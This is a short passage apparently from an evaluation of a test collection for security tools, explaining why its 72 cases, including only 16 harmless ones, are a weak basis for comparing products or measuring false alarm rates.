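The collection is less useful for choosing between products, because a vendor can memorise the cases or publish only a good result. The 16 harmless cases are also too few to measure false alarms well. If they are treated as a random sample, a tool that allows all 16 could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 19%. Cases that a tool doesn't support count as "not applicable", not as failures, so one tool could score 100% on 20 cases and another 95% on all 72. To compare scores, buyers need to know how many cases each tool ran.
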